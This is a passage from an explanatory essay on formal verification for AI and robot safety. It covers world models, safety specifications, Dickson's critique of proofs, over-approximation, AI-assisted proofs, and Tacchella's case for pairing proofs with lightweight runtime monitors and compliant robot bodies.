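- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model

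Verifying a walking policy requires the same parts, but the model covers only one robot and its surroundings. The guarantee doesn't depend on how developers produced the system or whether anyone can interpret it. If a full proof isn't feasible, the proposal also allows weaker guarantees, such as a bound on the probability of failure.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols rather than the world, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complicated to model, such as the human body. He added that even with a good model, nobody could measure the present state of the world precisely enough to use it. He also doubted that progress in AI would remove these obstacles in time.

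The first point is already part of the proposal, which promises a guarantee only relative to the world model. Over-approximation partly answers the next two. A model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen if it allows for everything that could happen, and a proof that covers a set of starting states requires knowing only that the real state is in the set. In the toy loop, a proof for every a from 1.1 to 1.3 doesn't require knowing the exact value of a.

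This works best when the physics is familiar and the possible errors are small. Engineers can measure a factory robot's friction and motor strength and add a margin. But nobody knows how to write a set of possibilities for a new pathogen's effect on the human body that is both complete and narrow enough to prove anything useful. Dickson's objections are therefore much stronger against guarantees for general AI systems than against those for a particular machine in a limited setting.

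Events since 2024 have partly answered the doubt about progress. AI can now do some of the work that made proofs laborious. Cao and colleagues, for example, obtained certificates from a language model. But Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from the equations, so it accepts a correct proof even if the equations misdescribe the robot. Better provers therefore don't remove the need to measure friction, delays and sensor faults.

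By late 2026, researchers could bound the gap between two models of a wheeled robot, but they had not proved that a full-body walking policy meets its specification even in its simulator. A guarantee about the physical robot would also require measuring the gap between the simulator and the robot.

Armando Tacchella, who with Luca Pulina proved some of the first properties of trained networks, says in the interview with Muehlhauser that verification before deployment probably can't keep a highly autonomous robot safe by itself. The calculations are too large, and most of the situations a robot will meet are hard to describe in advance. He expects engineers to combine designs that are correct by construction, proofs and tests during development, and light checks while the robot runs. Monitors, which a program could generate during design, would check a few safety conditions without complex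 inference, because a moving robot can't wait for a long calculation.

A monitor can detect some of the failures that a proof doesn't cover. A monitor that compared neighbouring LiDAR rays might have detected that part of a wall was missing from the readings, although the car would still have needed a safe response. Tacchella also wants robots to have softer, more compliant bodies, so that a mistake does less harm when the design, the proof and the monitor all fail to catch it.
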